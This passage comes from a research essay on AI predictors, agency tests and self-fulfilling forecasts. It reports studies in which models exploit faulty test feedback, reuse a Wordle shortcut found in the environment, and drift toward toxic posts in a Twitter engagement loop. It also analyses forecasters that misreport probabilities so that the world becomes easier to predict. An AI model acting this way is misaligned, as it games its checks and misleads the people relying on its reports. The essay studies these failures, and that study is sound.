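Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, directly measured the confidence of seven small open-weight models. They gave each model 50 difficult four-option science questions and inserted wrong answers as its earlier replies. They then drew 50 answers per question and calculated their entropy, which is 2 when the answers are spread evenly over the four options and 0 when they are all the same.

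| Model | No earlier answers | After two | After five | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

Repeating a wrong option ten times adds no information about the question, so the extra confidence has no basis.

Nam and colleagues also compared text attributed to the model with text from the user. Unlike a user's opinion, the model's own earlier output should not count as evidence. Yet on 56 controversial claims, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed their usual position in 28% of replies when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when it came from the user. In mathematics and coding, wrong suggestions did slightly more damage when they came from the user than when they were attributed to the model. One likely reason for the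 first result is that a speaker in a plausible transcript rarely changes sides without cause, though such consistency is poor evidence on a disputed question.

A model can still be misled by an error it has recognized. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested models on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and kept only the cases where the model had correctly judged the draft in its context to be wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did without a draft. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they had without a draft.

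Training can reduce the problem. Nam and colleagues trained models on conversations containing deliberate mistakes. The models became much better at ignoring other people's errors and inserted ones, but not reliably better at correcting themselves over several attempts. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3's "thinking" models, which write out reasoning before each answer, kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. They suggest this may be because reinforcement learning trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern, and because the program removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context. Deleting old turns also helped the models that did not write out reasoning.

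### Chain-of-thought

Reasoning text of this sort falls between internal use and release. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) describes an agent that works in turns. Given the context so far, x, the agent can either sample an action a directly, or first sample some reasoning r and then sample the action given both x and r. The agent's reasoning also stays in the context for later turns, along with the action and whatever the agent observed in response.

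Like a latent hypothesis, the reasoning may never be shown to a person. But the system normally samples one chain of reasoning and keeps it, whereas averaging would take many samples. The model's next choice is A with probability 0.9 if the chain describes the customer as clearly an expert, but 0.2 if it describes the customer as a novice. The system has no component like the Scientist AI's Predictor to check how probable the chain's claims are, so any doubt about them affects the choice only if the model writes it down.

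Reading its own text back also helps a model solve problems in which each step builds on the last, a benefit that averaging cannot provide. Sinha and colleagues report that without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps of the running-total task in one turn, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. Majority voting over parallel answers improved results only marginally. A partial sum is useful because the model commits to it, and leaving it in the context does no harm if it is correct.

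A hidden chain can also fix a choice that would otherwise stay open. Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a model playing 20 questions could record its object in an internal monologue that the player does not see. Once the monologue contains the word "bicycle", that word shapes every later answer the player receives, and regenerating the last reply should no longer change the object.

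Whether a chain of thought counts as internal depends on which boundary is meant. It has left the sampling step that produced it and entered the model's context. It may go no further, or the program may show it to a user, or the model may follow it with a tool call. If that call sends an email to the bank's customers, the reasoning affects them through the email, even if no one reads the chain of thought.

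### A Predictor that keeps no record

The Scientist AI's Predictor avoids this accumulation by being stateless. Bengio and colleagues use this term to mean that its output depends only on the current query and that it has no writable memory that lasts between queries. If a supervisor asks about the same bank on Monday and Tuesday with the same evidence, Monday's answer does not affect Tuesday's. Bengio and colleagues see this as a further safeguard against strategies that require carrying a plan across many queries.

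However, a language model with fixed weights is also stateless by itself. The same context always gives the same probabilities for the next token. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the surrounding program sends the whole transcript back with each new message. The two systems therefore differ in the programs around their models, and a Scaffold that copied the Predictor's earlier answers into later queries would give the system a memory again.

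For that case the design applies a remedy from Ortega and colleagues, whom Bengio and colleagues cite, and treats a released answer as an intervention in later queries. Q̃ denotes the answer the system releases, and Q denotes the Predictor's own estimate. The Predictor must be able to answer questions of the form "how probable is y, given x and do(Q̃ = 0.59)?", and the intervention may change its estimates of later events but not of earlier ones. If the Scaffold has published a 59% chance that the bank will fail, the Predictor may raise its estimate that depositors will withdraw money tomorrow, but it must not raise its estimate that the bank was hiding losses last year, because its own forecast is no evidence of that.

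Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching this with training statements in do(...) form and with small artificial situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome. They present it as a design requirement and have not yet shown that a trained network meets it. Meeting it also depends on the Scaffold labelling the answer correctly. If the 59% reached the Predictor through a newspaper that quoted it without naming the source, it would look like someone else's independent judgment.

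### Output that returns from the world

Text can leave a system, change something outside it and return as new input. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop. In the paper's example, an agent is asked to increase engagement on Twitter. It reads its earlier posts into its context and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. The model's weights do not change, so a test that scores single replies would miss the drift.

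*COBALT* (2026) found similar behaviour in programming when models received feedback from deliberately wrong test cases. The models could revise their code but not the tests. Even recent models frequently exploited the faulty feedback and drifted from the behaviour they had learned in training.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, in series of ten games and kept a memory from game to game. The environment contained the solution where the models could find it. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series. They often needed several games to discover the shortcut, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never used it in this configuration.

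Treating output as an intervention would not break these loops. The Wordle player has learned from the effects of its action that the answer is there to read, and the Twitter agent is right that controversy attracts attention. The rule for interventions keeps this kind of evidence. It prevents a model from drawing false conclusions from its own words, but not from using true conclusions to pursue a badly chosen target.

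A different kind of loop occurred in July 2025 with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok had praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler", and the posts were then deleted, as PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025) reported. A later Grok reply attributed the posts to "an earlier model iteration", according to PolitiFact. Within days, a new problem appeared in Grok 4. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about the "MechaHitler" episode.

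By that account, the text came back even though the model had no memory of it. The posts were gone from X, but other people's jokes about them remained, and a web search put those jokes into a fresh context. The jokes were good evidence that Grok had once used the name, but no evidence that Grok 4 had a surname. A stateless Predictor with web search could find the same material.

xAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the program places before every conversation. On questions about its own identity or preferences, Grok was no longer to trust third-party sources on the web or X. Another new line dealt with a separate habit that xAI had admitted, in which Grok 4 answered "What do you think?" by looking up what xAI or Musk had said. It told the model not to base its responses on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The first half of that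 list comes close to the rule of Ortega and colleagues in plain English, since it tells the model to give its predecessor's statements no weight as evidence. But the instruction about identity is much blunter than an intervention, because it also rules out accurate reports by people who had tested the model.

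## Tests for whether an output is an action or makes the system an agent

If a forecast becomes an action only when it leaves the system, then "non-agentic" might mostly describe how people use a system's outputs rather than the system itself. Bengio and colleagues posted a summary of their 2025 Scientist AI paper on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, and a user called raymond d raised an objection of this kind in reply.

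### The chess-move objection

The 2025 paper counts a chess engine as goal-directed and an ordinary classifier as not. raymond d answered that one could easily train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality. Nothing in the model itself would then make it an agent; the only difference would be that "its outputs are labelled as 'moves' rather than as 'classifications'". A language model, too, "merely" predicts the next token, whatever effects the text has. Almost any system looks non-agentic from some perspective, so finding one is weak evidence of safety.

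The comment also disputes the paper's claim that a Scientist AI has no situational awareness and no persistent goals. A powerful hypothesis generator would probably form hypotheses about itself, and mismatches between its world model and reality could work much like persistent goals, even if it had no hidden aims. Several world models might also fit the data equally well but give different, internally consistent sets of answers. A system that could choose among them would have a freedom that people might be unable to monitor. Averaging over theories is meant to remove this freedom, but a trained network can only approximate this average.

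Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the paper, replied that its arguments represented Bengio's views and offered a separate argument. MacDermott arranged training methods on a spectrum. The top is training a system on a company's share price while it takes many actions a second for years. Reinforcement learning for current language models is many steps lower. The bottom is training with an objective that depends directly on the system's outputs and not on what those outputs cause. MacDermott argued that training at the top almost guarantees a powerful agent, while training at the bottom is much less likely to produce one. Scaffolding might still turn a system trained at the bottom into an agent, but its owners could choose not to add any.

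raymond d accepted the spectrum and called the paper's direction promising, but doubted that the choice would be so easy. As soon as an oracle's outputs have a consistent causal route into the world, someone can scaffold an agent by accident, even without a feedback loop. Another commenter pointed out that less agentic training might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra computing power might bring back some of the agency.

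In a separate exchange in the same discussion, one commenter said that a system is an agent if people act on its advice in any way. Someone replied that this was mistaken, because training determines whether a model is an agent. A third suggestion was that the model might not be an agent by itself but might be one in combination with the way people use it.

### Effects and selection

Part of this dispute comes from confusing whether an output has effects with whether the system produced it because of those effects. A thermometer that shows 39°C may lead a parent to keep a child home from school, but it would have shown 39°C whatever the parent did. A child who wants to miss school can hold the thermometer against a lamp until it shows the same temperature. The parent reacts in the same way, but this time the child produced the reading to get that reaction, and wouldn't have done so if they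 had wanted to go to school.

MacDermott rejected the claim that an oracle is as much of an agent as any other system once somebody acts on its answers. Powerful agents are worrying because they select outputs to bring about certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. To do this, an agent has to change its outputs when people change how they will respond. An oracle's answers follow a criterion such as truth, which does not depend on the response, so its answers stay the same and the outcome changes when people respond differently. In a footnote, MacDermott set aside self-fulfilling prophecies, where the true answer does depend on the response.

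### The causal test

MacDermott had earlier helped turn this idea into a formal test in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so the rock is not an agent.

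In their smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it chose to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The ordinary causal graph has one arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to this graph. Each variable gets a mechanism variable, which specifies how the original variable depends on its causes. For the choice, the mechanism is the mouse's decision rule. For the position, it is how slippery the ice is, and for the last variable, it is where the cheese tends to be. Researchers can then change a mechanism, give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and see whether its decision rule changes too.

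| Chance of going where it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

To run the full test, researchers list the variables they can measure and set. For each pair, they change one variable while holding everything else fixed, and draw an arrow to the other if it changes. For the mouse, this produces arrows from the ice and the cheese's location to the decision rule.

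Two further experiments show why the rule responds. In one, the researchers cut the choice off from its consequences, for instance by making the mouse's position random. The mouse then has no reason to react when they move the cheese, so its earlier reactions must have depended on what the choice could bring about. In the other, they make the cheese equally easy to get from either square. The mouse stops reacting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The algorithm labels the mouse's choice a decision and getting the cheese its utility, the outcome the mouse values for its own sake.

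The experiment that cuts off consequences is the important one for predictors. A good weather forecast changes when the weather does, but it would change in the same way if nobody heard it, so on the formal test this response does not make the forecast a decision. On a loose reading of the definition, the same response would make every accurate forecaster an agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct graph under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally and that researchers can make every change in a way the agent can learn about. When an assumption fails, the resulting graph can be wrong. For example, the procedure identifies a person and a robot assistant who share a goal as a single agent.

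### Where the system begins and ends

Whether a system is an agent also depends on how much of its history counts as part of it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will behave as before, so by this test it is not an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where a policy with frozen weights generally does not adapt but the training process that produced it does. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. In these terms, consequence invariance requires that the process that creates the Predictor not respond to the effects of the Predictor's released answers.

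The result also depends on which variables the graph includes. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement-learning design with two parts, an actor that picks actions and a critic that predicts the reward of each. When the graph includes a variable for how closely the critic's predictions match the actual rewards, the algorithm labels the critic's prediction a decision. It therefore classifies the critic as an agent whose goal is accuracy, even though the critic only makes predictions.

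A Predictor would also be labelled an agent if its training score were in the graph, so the label is less informative than the goal that comes with it. The critic's predictions determine the actor's actions, and therefore the rewards the critic has to predict, so it could in principle improve its accuracy by steering those rewards. But a Predictor graded on a fixed set of past records cannot change them.

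A system that responds only to a model of people may still adapt to how it influences them. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender system maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of the user's actual clicks. Earlier researchers had judged this design safe because the recommender would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. But if engineers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how recommendations shift people's opinions would change the data, then the model, and finally the recommendations. Only the mechanism variables show whether the model was built this way, because the ordinary causal graph is the same in either case.

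### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas LawZero treats each pillar of agency as a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, proposes a continuous measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how well a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that the system pursues a given goal. For each achievable level of success at the goal, the method takes the most random policy that reaches that level, which assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and level of competence. The score comes from whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual behaviour.

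If a mouse has two options and heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy does the same, and it predicts the mouse's choices about 0.28 bits per choice better than a coin flip does. A mouse that always headed for the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0. A system whose outputs cannot affect the goal also scores 0, because every policy then succeeds equally often and the most random one is a coin flip.

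The measure doesn't require experiments on mechanisms, but it can give a predictor a high score for a goal the predictor doesn't have. Suppose high figures cause bank runs, and a forecaster honestly publishes high figures for weak banks and low figures for sound ones. It behaves exactly as a system would if its goal were for weak banks to fail and sound ones to survive, so it would score highly for that goal. Kenton and colleagues had criticised an earlier measure, based on how much a goal helps to compress a description of behaviour, for the same reason. That measure also depends only on a system's behaviour, so it can classify a rock that is optimal by accident as an agent.

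In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues suggested another behavioural sign: a system is probably aiming at an outcome if it reliably produces that outcome and unaimed behaviour almost never would. This criterion would not make the honest forecaster look suspicious, since any accurate and widely read forecast would have the same effect. It misses systems that steer towards outcomes that are easy to reach by chance.

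*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness depends on the observer. Kenton and colleagues partly agree, since which variables count as decisions or goals depends on which ones the modeller includes. But once the variables are fixed, an experiment can test whether a figure changes when depositors start reacting differently.

### Four uses of a prediction

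The test gives different results for four ways in which the bank forecast could be used.

In the first case, a hypothesis stays inside the calculation. It can still have effects outside, because leaving out the takeover moved the answer from 0.59 to 0.71 and closed the bank. The test depends on whether the Explainer's choice of hypotheses responds to such effects. Suppose the supervisor raises the threshold for closing a bank from 0.65 to 0.75. An Explainer that proposes whatever seems relevant would still propose the same hypotheses. One that had dropped the takeover in order to close the bank would now have to drop the cash shortage as well, which leaves only the hidden losses and an answer of 0.90. The test would classify this second Explainer's choice of hypotheses as a decision, even though its samples also never leave the system.

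In the second, the system releases a number without regard to its effects, and in the third, a program chooses the number because of its effects. The table gives made-up probabilities that the bank fails after each of three different numbers is released.

| How people react | Failure after 0.30 | Failure after 0.59 | Failure after 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High figures make depositors withdraw their money | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
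| High figures prompt a government rescue | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Nobody reads the figure | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

A forecaster that disregards its own influence releases 0.59 in every row, even though that figure has large effects in the first two. A program that aims to save the bank releases 0.30 in the first row and 0.90 in the second, while in the third its choice of figure makes no difference to that goal. The mouse shows the same pattern, so by this test the figure is a decision and the bank's survival is the program's goal. An observer who saw only a single release of 0.30 could not tell this program from an honest forecaster with poor information. The observer could distinguish them only by seeing what each releases when people react differently.

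A forecaster that corrects for its own influence falls between these two. It would also release different figures in the first two rows, but it would choose them to be accurate, whether or not the bank survives.

The fourth case is an outside program that queries the system for how to reach a goal and carries out the answer. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could build such a program by accident, and that feeding the resulting observations back into the system could also give it situational awareness.

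Suppose the goal is to keep the bank solvent, and the options are to sell bonds, borrow or cut lending. For each option, the program queries the Predictor for the probability that an expert with this goal would choose it next. The program carries out the most probable option, adds the result to the context and repeats the queries. The Predictor returns the same probabilities as it would if a historian had entered the same queries out of curiosity. Its weights do not change, and only the program keeps a record.

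Now suppose demand for bonds collapses. After a few rounds, the record shows that selling bonds raises little cash, so the Predictor estimates that an expert would borrow instead, and the program borrows. The system as a whole has adapted to a change in what its actions achieve, so it passes the test for an agent. The Predictor's estimate also changed, but it would have changed just as much if the program had ignored it, as long as the record still showed how much cash bond sales raised.

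The result depends on treating the program and the Predictor as one system. If the graph has separate variables for the Predictor's answer and the program's action, the test may find no agent, because the Predictor only answers accurately and the code only carries out the option with the highest probability. Kenton and colleagues warn that the graph's level of detail can affect whether the test discovers agents. In their actor-critic example, a graph that treated the actor as a mere mechanism hid the fact that the system was trying to influence its reward. They corrected this by modelling both the actor and the critic as agents, and a coarser graph that merged the two also gave the right answer. For the bank, this means testing the whole loop as well as its parts.

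The guardrail in the 2026 design may stop such a loop from taking harmful actions, but the loop still adapts in pursuit of its goal and remains an agent.

### How far routing alone can go

The chess example leaves out the step of choosing and playing a move. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and a classifier can rate all 20 without playing any. Some program has to take the highest-rated move and play it. That program may be a single line of code, but it selects a move for its expected effect on the game, which the classifier does not do. The same is true in the bank example, where the program picks the option that an expert would most probably choose.

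The objection is stronger for a model that predicts which move a grandmaster would play and samples one. Sending the sample to the board is enough to play strong chess, without a program to compare ratings. The selection took place earlier, when grandmasters chose their moves to win, and the model learned to predict those choices. If the rules changed so that the checkmated player won, the frozen model would still play for checkmate, much as the thermostat keeps switching a rewired heater. Language models trained on human writing are in a similar position, because people choose much of what they write for its effects on readers.

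The question put to a system can also cause its output to be selected for its effects. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion imagined asking an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installing the answer. Even if the oracle selects answers only for their truth, the true answer to "which code would make this robot most effective?" is code selected for its effects. The commenter asked whether an oracle used in such an obvious way might exert "optimization pressure on the world". In this example it would, and the goal would come from the person who asked the question.

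raymond d is therefore right that routing alone can make an unchanged predictor a component of an agent, provided that the selection has already happened in the data or the question, or that the surrounding code performs it. The argument does not establish that every released output is a move in this sense. A rain forecast can make thousands of people carry umbrellas without anyone having selected it for that purpose. Nor does keeping samples internal rule out selection, as the Explainer that tries to close the bank demonstrates.

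MacDermott and raymond d both accept that scaffolding can turn an oracle into an agent. MacDermott thinks a scaffolded feedback loop could be as dangerous as long-horizon reinforcement learning, but is much less worried about a plan that an oracle writes for people to follow. Their remaining disagreement is mainly about how people will behave. The safety gained by not building the loop depends on how many users would choose not to build it when a few lines of code would get the work done.

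## How a released prediction can change what it predicts

In defending oracles, MacDermott set aside self-fulfilling prophecies, where the true answer depends on how people respond to the prediction. If publishing a 59% chance that a bank will fail frightens its depositors and raises the chance to 65%, the published estimate is now too low. Publishing 65% instead may frighten them more and raise the chance again.

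A reaction function f describes how the probability of an event depends on the published forecast. If a forecaster publishes the number p, the event has probability f(p). The forecast is correct if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, write the same condition as F = P(Y | do(F)), where F is the forecast and Y the outcome. The do(...) marks an intervention, so the reaction function includes only the effect of publication, not the tendency for alarming forecasts to appear when banks are already in trouble.

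If nobody reacts, f has the same value for every p, and that value is the one correct forecast. If people do react, f may rise or fall as p increases. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, so forecasting a run makes one more likely. Drivers who avoid a predicted traffic jam are hermits, so forecasting a jam makes it less likely. Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that influences its own outcome in either direction.

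### Whether a correct public forecast exists

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Adjusting the forecast to allow for this reaction would only cause another reaction, and so on without end. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy. One of his examples was a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent.

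Two works published in 1954 answered Morgenstern. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can win votes for the leading candidate or for the underdog. Both works showed that a correct public forecast exists if the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

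Let f(p) be the probability of an event after the forecast p is released. If f is continuous, at least one forecast is correct, meaning that f(p) = p. Since f(0) cannot be below 0 and f(1) cannot be above 1, the difference f(p) − p is zero or positive at p = 0 and zero or negative at p = 1, so it must be zero for some p from 0 to 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same argument as a drawing exercise in which a pencil line from the left side of a square to the right side has to touch the diagonal. With more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

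The made-up bank that the government may rescue fails with probability 0.60 after a published forecast of 0.30 and with probability 0.50 after a forecast of 0.59. The first forecast is too low and the second too high, so if the probability of failure changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast between them is correct. If the change is linear, the correct forecast is about 0.52.

Grunberg and Modigliani's proof does not show how to find the correct forecast. They said so in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), a reply to Roger Buck, who had read their theorem as describing a forecaster who publishes one falsified prediction after another until one comes true. To get the forecast right the first time, a forecaster has to know the reaction function. As Palacio-Vera points out, this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist that no forecaster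 ever discovers. Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Reactions that jump

Suppose the government rescues every bank whose published probability of failure is at least 0.5. A rescued bank fails with probability 0.2, and a bank that isn't rescued fails with probability 0.8. Any forecast below 0.5 then leads to a failure probability of 0.8, and any forecast of 0.5 or more leads to 0.2, so no forecast is correct. A forecaster who publishes 0.8 observes a failure rate of 0.2, and after publishing 0.2 observes a rate of 0.8. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which brought the subject into machine learning, gives a more extreme version in which the outcome is certain on either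 side of the threshold.

Such jumps are likely wherever people act on a cutoff, as when doctors treat every patient above a certain risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence of such a jump in the graduation rates of Wisconsin's public schools.

Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for these cases. The forecaster could publish a 0.2 probability that the bank fails if the government rescues it and 0.8 if the government does not, and both would be correct whatever the government decides. This works because the forecast affects the bank only through the rescue decision. If the forecast also frightened depositors, it would again influence the outcome it predicts. Boeken and colleagues prove that, when the forecaster knows only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist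 only if its conditions cover every route from the forecast to the outcome.

### A bank run with three correct forecasts

A continuous reaction can have several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

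f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The subtracted product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of these forecasts is correct if published. The slope of f at each point shows what happens to a forecast that starts nearby. The last column gives the expected log score. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and scores closer to zero are better.

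| Published forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Slope of f | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.225 | −0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | −0.325 |

Suppose the newspaper observes how often runs follow its forecast at many similar banks, publishes that frequency as its next forecast, and repeats this. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the remaining error by roughly the slope, so errors shrink near 0.1 and 0.9 but grow by about a fifth per round near 0.6. After 22 rounds, a newspaper that starts at 0.59 publishes about 0.11, and one that starts at 0.61 publishes about 0.88. A forecast of 0.6 would be correct, but repeated corrections starting close to 0.6 never reach it, which supports Grunberg and Modigliani's objection to Buck.

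The two outer points have the same expected log score, because an event with probability 0.1 is as hard to forecast as one with probability 0.9. A forecaster restricted to correct answers and judged only on this score would have no reason to prefer the safe bank to the run.

### A forecaster that counts its own influence

Now suppose the forecaster knows f and may publish any number. It chooses the one with the highest expected log score after the public has reacted, which means maximising

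f(p) ln p + (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p).

| Published forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 0.086 | −0.301 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | −0.325 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | −0.325 |
| 0.95 | 0.928 | −0.264 |
| 0.973 | 0.937 | −0.252 |
| 0.99 | 0.943 | −0.271 |

The forecaster's best choice is to predict about 0.973, which makes the probability of a run about 0.937. The forecaster thus makes a run likely and also misreports its probability. Its prediction implies a 2.7% chance that the bank avoids a run, but the true chance is 6.3%. In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, its public prediction is 0.973 and its private one is 0.937.

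The forecaster's choice comes from a slight asymmetry in how readers react, not from any preference for bank runs that it was given. A forecast close to 1 raises the probability of a run to almost 0.946, leaving about a 5.4% chance of no run, while a forecast close to 0 lowers the probability only to about 0.081, so a run is the easier outcome to predict. The best low forecast, 0.055, scores −0.301. If readers were more easily reassured than frightened, the same forecaster would keep the bank safe and understate the remaining risk of a run.

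Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide any such improvement into learning, which fits the forecast to the world as it is, and steering, which moves the world to a state where forecasts score better. Suppose the newspaper has settled on a forecast of 0.9 and considers publishing 0.973 instead. If the probability of a run stayed at 0.9, the new forecast would worsen the score from −0.325 to −0.386. But publishing it raises the probability, and this steering improves the score by 0.134, more than offsetting the loss of accuracy.

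The log score at least discourages certainty, because its penalty is unlimited if an event happens that the forecaster called impossible. The quadratic score penalizes the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so its penalty is limited. In this example, it would lead the forecaster to announce a run with probability 1, although the bank would still have a 5.4% chance of avoiding one.

### How far the best-scoring report can be from the truth

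Both scores are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that when a forecast has no influence on the outcome, reporting one's true belief gives a better expected score than any other report. The log score, with its sign reversed, is also the loss that language models minimise in pretraining. Oesterheld and colleagues asked how much of this incentive to report true beliefs remains when forecasts influence outcomes.

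For the log score, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives a condition that any best report strictly between 0 and 1 must meet:

p − f(p) = f′(p) p(1 − p) ln(p / (1 − p)).

The left side is the misreport, which is zero at a fixed point. The right side must then be zero too, which happens only if the reaction has zero slope there or p is exactly one half. The bank's reaction has a slope of 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so neither 0.1 nor 0.9 can be the best report.

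Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the optimal report is normally not a fixed point, meaning a report that is still accurate after people react to it. If a reaction function is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth and spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no report that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is both optimal and a fixed point. The theorem does not apply to forecasts that nobody reacts to, because it requires a distribution that does not favour exactly flat reactions. Even a weak reaction can make an honest report suboptimal. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there are reactions that dampen the forecast's influence and have a single fixed point, yet give some other report a better expected score.

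The misreport is at most the strength of the reaction multiplied by how fast the best attainable score rises as the outcome becomes more certain, divided by how steeply the rule penalizes inaccuracy. For the quadratic score and a yes-or-no question, this bound is half the steepest slope of f. If raising the forecast by one percentage point never changes the probability by more than 0.2 points, the report is off by at most 10 percentage points.

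Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reactions to forecasts over five outcomes to see what errors are typical. They were able to identify the report with the best quadratic score in 948 of them. The distance between that report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.100 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. They conclude that errors greater than 5 to 10% are common in this setting. The reactions were random mathematical functions, and the forecast often strongly influenced the probabilities, so these figures are not estimates of how much a real newspaper or AI system would misreport.

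For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules can keep the misreport as small as the designer likes, if the designer knows a limit on the slope. These rules must punish errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Under Oesterheld and colleagues' formula, with a maximum slope of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the penalty for the same small error is about 130,000 times as large near two thirds as near one half. An AI system trained with such a rule might learn very little about probabilities near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small. When there are several fixed points, even a suitable rule favours either the highest or the lowest.

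Forecasters can still have an incentive to misreport when their forecasts are conditional. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that also applies to a supervisor with two ways of saving a bank. The first works with probability 0.5 and the second with 0.25, and the supervisor tries whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets an expected quadratic score of −0.25. A forecaster that falsely rates the first method at 0.2 makes the supervisor try the second and gets a better expected score, about −0.19, because the second method usually fails and its outcome is therefore easier to predict. This halves the bank's chance of survival, and no outcome reveals that the forecast was false because nobody tries the first method.

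Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules cannot prevent this in general. They suggest scoring the gap between the forecast and the probabilities that result from it, so that a forecaster earns nothing by making the world more predictable. For the newspaper's bank, that gap is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.018 at 0.973. But the principal who pays the forecaster has to estimate the resulting probabilities from outcomes, and the estimators Boeken and colleagues propose need at least two outcomes under each condition that occurs. A single forecast about one bank would not provide enough outcomes, but a newspaper that covers many similar banks could.

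### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues extended the question from single forecasts to models that make predictions about many people and are retrained on new data. They distinguish two senses in which a model can be the best available. A performatively stable model has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

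In a hypothetical loan case, with numbers chosen to fit the coin-flip example, a bank charges applicants more interest if it thinks they will default, and the higher interest makes default more likely. For one group of applicants, the probability of default after a prediction p is 0.6 + 0.2p. When the bank predicted a 0.5 probability of default for everyone in the group, 70% defaulted.

| Model | Prediction | Resulting probability of default | Expected squared error |
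|---|---|---|---|
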